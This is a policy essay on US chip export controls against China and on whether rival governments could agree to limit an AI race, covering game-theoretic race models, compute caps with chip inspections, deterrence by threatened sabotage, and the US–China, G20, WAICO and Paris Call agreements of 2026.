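Another objection is that the shortage of chips has led Chinese developers to make better use of them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they adapted with chips that complied with the export rules, improved software, and models that needed less computing power.

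DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, American chips that complied with the first export controls. The model's success shows that the first rules had a large gap, but it is little evidence of how DeepSeek would have done without American chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents the success as a dilemma for supporters of controls, in which either the ban worked and DeepSeek did not need American chips, or DeepSeek got illegal chips and the ban failed. This leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek used American chips legally.

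Efficiency gains also help the country with more chips. If China has one unit of computing power and the US has ten, an idea that doubles efficiency gives China the equivalent of two units and, once American developers copy it, gives the US the equivalent of 20. Copying is easy when Chinese developers publish their methods. Anthropic adds that finding such ideas takes many experiments, which also require chips.

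A secret breakthrough, by contrast, would benefit only its inventor. Export controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for one, but leave them fewer chips to test their ideas.

### What the controls cost

In The Cairo Review, Triolo puts the cost of disruption to companies such as Nvidia, ASML and Samsung at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown. He expects the losses to reduce their research budgets for a decade. Nvidia did have much to lose, since it earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

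Nvidia's actual loss depends on whether its suppliers could have made more chips. As long as TSMC and the memory makers are at full capacity, Nvidia can sell other customers the chips it would have sent to China. The Institute for Progress notes that H200s and Blackwells compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so producing more for China could mean producing less for Americans. The loss would be much larger if demand elsewhere fell. Companies that sell chipmaking machines have fewer alternative buyers, because few companies build advanced chip factories.

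Triolo also argues that the US drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, and that both still resist parts of the controls. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that loosening controls by selling H200s to China also risked alienating crucial allies. The Dutch government has asked ASML to give up sales to China, so it has reason to object when the US lets Nvidia sell there.

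His most serious warning is about war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI using chips from Taiwan, it might be provoked into acting against the island. That would hurt China badly, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in semiconductor supply, but a government that feared permanent subordination might accept the harm. However, the prospect of American AGI would alarm Beijing even if China could buy every chip it wanted, so ending the controls would remove only part of the danger.

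Triolo says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to its military, and that American officials ignore what AI could do for Chinese healthcare and climate research. Both are fair reasons to weigh the harm that controls do to ordinary people. But a civilian company's model can still have military uses. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy DeepSeek models, and China's government could demand access to others.

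### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling Nvidia chips to China would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Each sale would deny money to Huawei and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, and Washington could later threaten to stop supplies.

The Institute for Progress gives two reasons to doubt that selling American chips to China would reduce Huawei's sales. Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so American chips would mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei by requiring some buyers to use domestic chips. McGuire estimates that sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029.

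Beijing's behaviour so far supports these doubts. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's use of the word "addicted" angered Chinese officials because it recalled how Britain forced opium on China, and they told developers not to buy the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) found that allowing H200 sales helped Chinese companies in the short term but did not seem to weaken China's push for domestic chips. The chips held up in Hong Kong are further evidence, because China cannot become dependent on chips its government keeps out.

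Some proposals fall between a ban and free sales. The Carnegie Endowment has suggested that Washington could release H200 chips slowly and use each shipment as leverage. AI Frontiers proposes exporting chips that are only as good as those China can make itself, to hold the American advantage at a fixed, favourable level.

By Epoch AI's figures, the US could sell China many chips and still keep a fixed advantage in new computing power. If all of Nvidia's 2026 output went to either the US or China, and nobody smuggled or rented chips, the US could sell China about 1.3 million H200s and still gain ten times as much new computing power as China. China's supply for the year would rise from the equivalent of 880,000 H100s to almost 2.2 million, while the US would keep the equivalent of 21.7 million. This might suit someone who cares mainly about America's economic lead, but it would worry someone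 who thinks one well-supplied Chinese developer is enough for the US to lose the race.

### Why chip controls do little about today's repression

Contracts in *AI-tocracy* show that China's police were buying facial recognition for years before the first chip controls in October 2022. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Neither the police's facial recognition nor the surveillance in Xinjiang required a frontier model.

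By a rough calculation, such work needs few chips. Suppose that censors want a small language model to read a billion posts a day, each about 100 tokens long. If one chip can read 5,000 tokens a second, the job takes about 230 chips. Even if that estimate is 100 times too low, the job takes 23,000 chips, less than 2% of what Huawei will make in 2026. A government that considers censorship essential would find those chips even in a severe shortage.

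More ambitious repression could need far more chips. East Germany's secret police had one full-time employee for every 178 people. The same ratio in China would mean about 7.9 million AI officers, each following individual people, reading their messages and deciding what to do next. If one chip could run ten of them, China would need 790,000 chips, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Controls might delay such a system. But if the computing power it needed fell 13-fold a year, as the price of a given level of AI performance has, China would need about 60,000 chips after one year.

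Chip controls are therefore better suited to delaying the automated state that Amodei fears than to helping people the police already watch. Limiting sales of cameras, databases and identification software to police would address present repression more directly. American policy also doesn't target all authoritarian states, since the United States sells advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

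Triolo says that no government would put sensitive surveillance or military data in a foreign cloud. He is probably right, so the November 2026 rule will rarely stop such work directly. It could still have an indirect effect. A Chinese company that trains its commercial models in Malaysia leaves more chips at home for the state, and if it loses access to the Malaysian chips, it will compete for domestic ones. The police and the army would probably get theirs first, so civilian companies would bear most of the shortage.

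The military case for export controls is stronger than the case based on repression, because a better model could matter a great deal in cyberattacks or weapons design. Tech Policy Press cites a report of hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. This is good evidence that the chips are useful to them, but we can't tell from the number of attempts how many succeeded. Since the armed forces can claim domestic chips before anyone else, export controls probably limit them mainly by weakening the models that Chinese companies can train.

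### Why the gap between models can't measure the effect

People on both sides often judge the controls by how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. The figure they need is

Effect of controls = Lag with controls − Lag without controls

How far Chinese models lag does not by itself show how much export controls have slowed them. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind. If they would have been four months behind without the controls, the controls added two months. If they would have been three months ahead, the controls added nine.

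The main alternative explanation is a lack of money. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese AI laboratories lacked computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little largely because they cannot buy enough chips. Both explanations can be true, because a company with few chips serves fewer customers and so has less money to buy chips.

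Other factors shrink the gap. Distillation lets Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, while chip smuggling and rentals weaken the controls. RAND notes that a country short of chips can still give a few leading developers enough to build competitive models. The shortage would then limit how many developers can compete and how widely companies can use AI, even if the country's best models were nearly equal to American ones.

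To help isolate the effect of export controls, researchers could compare Chinese developers with developers elsewhere, such as in Europe, that have similar budgets and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. If the Chinese developers progressed more slowly, the controls would be a likely reason. If they kept pace or did better, funding might explain more of the gap between them and American companies. Differences in talent and access to data would still make the result harder to interpret.

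The November 2026 rule offers a better test because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Its effects may already be large. 大G看科技 cites reports that Nvidia told server makers to stop shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and that Tencent lost a $7 billion lease on about 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle after US officials raised concerns. Researchers could compare developers that relied on rented foreign chips with developers that relied on Huawei's:

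Effect of the rule = Change for developers that rented − Change for the others

Suppose developers in both groups used to take four months to improve their models by a set amount. After the rule, the first group takes seven months and the second takes five. Something else may have slowed both groups by a month, so the rule would account for the other two months of the first group's delay.

This comparison would probably underestimate the effect, because companies that lost foreign chips would start buying Huawei's and leave fewer for the second group. There are few developers to compare, and existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences. Researchers would need to follow each group for at least a year, using private tests. They should also record how many customers each company turns away, since a shortage may reduce AI use before it reduces model quality.

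Measuring the controls' effect on repression would take different data. *AI-tocracy* matched police contracts to local unrest before the controls began in October 2022. Extending those records to later years would show whether police then bought less AI or paid more for it, especially for systems that needed restricted chips. If purchases and prices of those systems changed in the same way as for systems that ran on ordinary hardware, the controls would have made little difference to the police, however far behind China's frontier models were.

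## What rival governments could agree on, and what they have agreed

Export controls are meant to hold China back without its consent. Rival governments could instead agree on limits, but agreement is hard if both expect whoever builds AGI first to win everything.

### Why a single prize rewards risk

Suppose two states are racing to build AGI. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance of a shared disaster, such as losing control of the technology, that leaves both with nothing. If one state cuts its safety work while its rival stays careful, its chance of winning, provided there is no disaster, rises to 70%, but the chance of disaster rises to 30%. The race is then worth

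(1 − Chance of disaster) × (Chance of winning × Winner's share + Chance of losing × Loser's share)

If the winner takes the whole prize of 100, staying careful is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, and cutting safety is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, staying careful is still worth 45, but cutting safety is worth only 0.7 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40) = 37.8.

The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose that if both cut safety, they are again equally likely to win and the chance of disaster is 50%.

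| This state | Its rival | Value if the winner takes all | Value if the split is 60 to 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 45 | 45 |
| Cuts safety | Careful | 49 | 37.8 |
| Careful | Cuts safety | 21 | 32.2 |
| Cuts safety | Cuts safety | 25 | 25 |

When the winner takes all, each state does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, so both cut it and get 25 each, instead of the 45 each would get if neither did. Both would gain from a treaty, but each would gain even more by secretly breaking it. With a 60 to 40 split, each state does better by maintaining safety whatever the other does, so a treaty would hardly need inspectors. With these numbers, cutting safety starts to benefit a state when the winner takes more than about 86 of the 100.

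A government may also think that losing is worse than the disaster. If the loser's share is −50 and the winner still gets 100, being careful is worth 22.5 and cutting safety is worth 38.5. A government that expects an authoritarian rival to use AGI for permanent domination might well think this way, so the fear of misuse can make a race more dangerous.

Both governments also have to believe that cutting safety makes disaster much more likely. If they think it adds two percentage points of risk instead of 20, cutting safety is the better choice even with the 60 to 40 split, with an expected value of 47.5 against 45 for keeping it. Shared evidence about the risk could therefore change what governments do even without a treaty.

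### How a lead and hostility affect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a more general version. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

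Suppose there are two teams, both know that one is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by choosing a level of safety just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore take the extra risk if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ / e

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without tempting the follower to undercut it. These are the resulting chances that the winner's AI is safe:

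| Size of lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity ½ | Enmity ⅓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The 60 to 40 split gives an enmity of a third, because the loser gets two thirds as much as the winner. If the winner gets everything, the enmity is 1.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Rivals who know they are close lead each other to take fewer safety precautions. So governments that want to build trust might do better to share information about safety measures than about how advanced their models are.

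The model assumes that being safer always means being slower, which may be too pessimistic because companies' systems also need to be reliable to sell. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so the model helps explain what an agreement has to change but can't show whether one would last.

### Sharing the benefits

The most direct remedy is to make losing the race to AGI less bad. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In their example, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, and half of any profits above 10% of world output. Governments could similarly promise each other a share of money, medicines or access to models.

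A promise to pay the loser can change behaviour even though a country with a decisive advantage could stop paying. Suppose the winner in the first example has promised to give the loser 40, and one state privately intends to keep everything if it wins. That state will still do better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 42% chance that its rival would pay. Its expected payoff is 45 + 18p if it is careful and 49 + 8.4p if it is not, where p is the chance of payment.

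Governments could make payment more likely by giving rivals assets before the race ends, such as shares in AI companies or data centres on the rivals' territory that run the leading models. The shares could still be frozen, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and a data centre's foreign supplier could withhold the next model.

Sharing also conflicts with the aim of preventing misuse. If AI income works like oil income, a large yearly payment would make an authoritarian government less dependent on its citizens. Payment in medicines or cheap electricity would be harder to spend on police, though the government could still spend on police whatever it saved on hospitals. And no payment makes up for military inferiority, which the losing state may fear most.

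### A joint project

Rival states could also build AGI together, so that none of them loses. Supporters often compare this with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Members would pool chips and researchers at a few sites, ban larger projects elsewhere, and divide control of the finished model so that no single government could copy it or give it a forbidden task.

The US proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled every dangerous nuclear activity, and the US would have given up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. A joint AI project would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. American companies would have to share their best methods before they could be sure that China had no secret project. China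 would have to stop its own projects while the US was still ahead.

Rival governments sometimes build things together. The US, China and Russia are all members of ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France. But ITER is far behind schedule, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. Companies racing for AGI would not wait that long for a joint project unless their governments forced them to.

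Bostrom's worry about monopoly also applies to a joint project. If the project succeeded, it would be the only source of AGI, and whoever captured it would have no competitor. Dividing control between governments makes capture harder, but one of those governments would be China's, which could use its vote to block any rule against domestic repression. Democracies could exclude China, but the project would then be one side in the race.

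### Limits on training, and how to check them

A more modest agreement would let each country keep its own AI industry but ban training above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would need some way to check compliance, because a country running a secret project would gain most when everyone else had stopped. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

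*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described a method for monitoring how chips are used to train AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the records matched the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock.

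Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips had broken the rules and inspectors chose n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Checking 500 chips would easily be enough, even in a data centre with 100,000. If 1% of the chips had been used to break the rules, the check would have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one.

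This works only for chips that inspectors know about. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by so much that several hidden clusters of 100,000 chips could exist. But a cluster of that size would need roughly 140 megawatts of electricity and give off enough heat for satellites to detect. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock would also matter less each year as old chips wore out.

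Better algorithms are a harder problem. At the fourfold annual improvement that Amodei guessed at, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train in the first year would take 25,000 a year later and about 1,600 after three years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would apply to ordinary businesses and universities. They could also restrict research on training methods, but this would be much harder to check than data centres. A limit on computing power may therefore last only a few years, though it could still be worth having if safety researchers used the time well.

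A pause would also set the leader back more than the follower. China would like an agreement that let the follower keep going until it caught up, but it would be almost impossible to persuade Washington to accept one. Freezing both sides immediately would appeal to Washington and be very hard for China to accept.

Hardware that reports its location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require, could help verify a treaty as well as catch smugglers. But China would have to trust the reports, and in July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip, including possible tracking. Both governments would probably have to examine the design and make some of the inspection equipment together.

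### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain an AI race without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It might begin by spying, then interfere with the training or the power supply, and finally threaten physical attacks on the data centres. If each side expected this, neither would try to dominate. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

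The threat of sabotage wouldn't need to be very reliable in the first example. Cutting safety is worth 49 and staying careful is worth 45, so an 8% chance that sabotage would leave the offender with nothing is enough to deter cutting safety. But the saboteur has to distinguish reckless projects from careful ones. If it also wrecked 5% of careful projects by mistake, it would have to stop about 13% of reckless ones to have the same effect.

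The main difficulty is recognising a reckless project. AI improves by small steps, without a signal as clear as a missile launch, and a model that summarises documents may run on the same chips as one that designs weapons. A government might strike too early out of fear, or too late to make a difference. A finished model can also be copied to many sites in hours. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that large data centres are hard to hide and that spies can follow what companies are doing. They also want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

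Spies may well learn which company is training a large model, but they would find it much harder to tell from outside how close the model was to improving itself. A lead would probably matter most at that stage. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could also start the war it was meant to prevent. I expect the threat of such an attack to work best as a way to enforce a limit both sides had already agreed on, because they would then know what counts as a violation.

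### Would an American lead make China readier to negotiate?

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all expect a clear American lead to help get China to negotiate. Tegmark thinks that openly seeking dominance gives the other side a strong reason to race harder and hide its progress, as do Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*.

The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* shows what they disagree about. Safety depends on the leader's lead divided by the enmity between rivals (Δ/e), so a longer lead helps only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion. If the lead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 50% to 75%. If the effort to get that lead doubles enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 37.5%. Nobody has measured either quantity for the US and China.

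Cold War history doesn't settle whether military strength helps a state get a rival's agreement. In 1946 the US had a nuclear monopoly but could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles after NATO had deployed its own in western Europe. But that deployment first caused the Soviet Union to walk out of the talks, and the treaty may owe more to Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power.

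In 2026 the American and Chinese sides have each described the other as negotiating from weakness. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* interprets Beijing's conduct in May as an attempt to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk at the September summit because it feared that China was getting ahead. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the diplomacy, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead.

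The US rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still reached an understanding on military AI. New controls evidently do not prevent all agreement. But this understanding did not require either side to give up chips, money or secrets, so it is weak evidence of whether they could agree to something that did.

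### What China proposes

China's main official text is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for equal rights to develop and use AI, help for developing countries, and AI that always remains under human control. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries. It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is obviously aimed at American chip controls.

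Xi made the same complaint more gently at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to Xinhua's readout, he said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, jointly prevent the abuse of AI, and keep the technology under human control.

The objection has some merit. A country that can't buy advanced chips has less to lose from refusing a treaty, and it may reasonably suspect that limits on training are another way to keep it behind. But China has used unilateral measures too, including sweeping controls on rare earths, and its wish for better chips is as consistent with an ambition to overtake the US as with a wish for equal development.

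In July 2026 China created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to promote its approach. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body that will promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents it as an effort to shape the rules outside the United Nations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

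None of the aims that Xinhua lists for WAICO limit what members may build. Without the US as a member, WAICO also could not restrain a race between the two leading countries. It could still matter a good deal to countries that build no frontier models, because it gives them a say in technical standards and a source of training and equipment. These ties could also help Chinese companies sell their systems.

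### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither power has accepted any limit on training or any inspection of its data centres. What they agreed during 2026 is much smaller.

At their first summit of the year, in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the foreign ministry's confirmation but no agenda. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, when Biden was president.

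The September summit in Washington produced a name for the talks and a promise of a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had focused on the channel in the preparatory meetings and that some people compared it to the Cold War hotline. It is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

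The two governments published almost identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House says that the countries agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. This difference is harmless in itself, but the two sides would need a shared definition of the technology in a treaty that limited it.

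Even a loosely defined channel between governments could be useful. If criminals in China used an AI agent to attack American hospitals and Washington suspected the Chinese army, a quick denial and help in tracing the attackers might prevent retaliation. This would not require inspectors, because a government that had nothing to do with the attack would have good reason to cooperate. But a channel only helps if both sides answer, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

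China and the US also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report (Wu, 2026), quotes experts who thought such working groups could keep problems from escalating, although the summit brought no major breakthrough.

Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen the day before, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This understanding covers much more than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

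It is also much harder to apply. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. A commander who approves a machine's list of 200 targets in a minute is as much "involved" as one who studies a single target for an hour. "Major" could exclude a small drone attack that starts a large war. An inspector could not tell much by looking at a drone, because a software update can remove the need for human approval overnight.

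The understanding may still have some effect, because officers on both sides can cite it when they argue against giving a system more autonomy. Generals already have their own reasons to want control over their weapons. The two armed forces could make the understanding more convincing by describing their approval procedures to each other and investigating accidents together.

### Wider declarations, and the G20

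Other governments want rules that cover more than the two leading countries. They disagree with Washington about whether to create a new institution to apply them.

The US held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2026. Before the group's technology ministers met in September, an American official said the US would urge members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that the G20 can't compel anyone, but that governments often cite its language when they make their own rules. The statement the ministers agreed on covers AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes its purpose as faster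 innovation, investment and growth.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call comes closer to verification than the agreements between Washington and Beijing because it includes outside testing, although each company can decide that a test is not appropriate.

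On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to create a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. They have not agreed to do so. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue this goal despite the American campaign against new institutions.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use it to seek a global agreement on AI and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, citing Politico). On 30 November his office named the proposal the Manchester Compact and listed its subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. There is no text for governments to sign yet. Disclosure would probably be the easiest part to agree on, because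 the US and China have already accepted the idea of a channel for incidents.

Before that, the G20's leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami (schedule as of 5 December). Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the summit. Tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce are still unsettled, so trade may take up most of their time. The clearest sign of progress on AI would be a published definition of an incident, or a named office on each side that has to answer the other's calls.

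### Repression and economic concentration

The agreements of 2026 contain almost nothing on the two dangers that make an authoritarian lead frightening, repression at home and lasting economic dominance.

| Agreement | Binding limits on AI | Means of checking | Repression | Economic concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO, July | None announced | None announced | No | Yes, through help for poorer countries |
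| G20 ministers' statement, September | None | None | No | Only through general aims for growth |
| US–China incident channel, September | None | Each side can see whether the other answers | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | None, it is a political promise | None announced | No | No |
| Paris Call, November | None, it is a political promise | Outside tests "where appropriate" | Not among its reported promises | Not among its reported promises |

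The Shenzhen understanding requires human involvement in military action, but it probably does little to limit repression. It doesn't cover the police. More importantly, a ruler who personally ordered an army of machines to attack would satisfy the requirement.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, which they often cite to justify surveillance. The US, Britain and the EU signed the convention. China did not take part in the negotiations.

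Beijing is unlikely to accept an international rule about how it treats its citizens, because in its 2023 initiative it insisted on national sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Democracies could agree among themselves not to sell surveillance AI to police in authoritarian states. They could check one another's compliance from export licences and purchasing contracts, which is far easier than inspecting a model. Beraja and colleagues counted almost as many international surveillance deals by American companies as by Chinese ones, so the restriction would have some effect, although Chinese suppliers would take part of the business.

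Economic concentration should be easier to discuss, because most countries expect to buy their AI from abroad. WAICO is the only one of these agreements to make it a central concern, but the help offered so far is small. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or fewer than 50 each if more than 100 countries take part. Promises of continued access to models and chips would help these countries more, and would be easy to check because a customer notices at once when a supplier cuts it off. To make them, however, Washington and Beijing would each have to give up a means of pressure they have used in the past two years.
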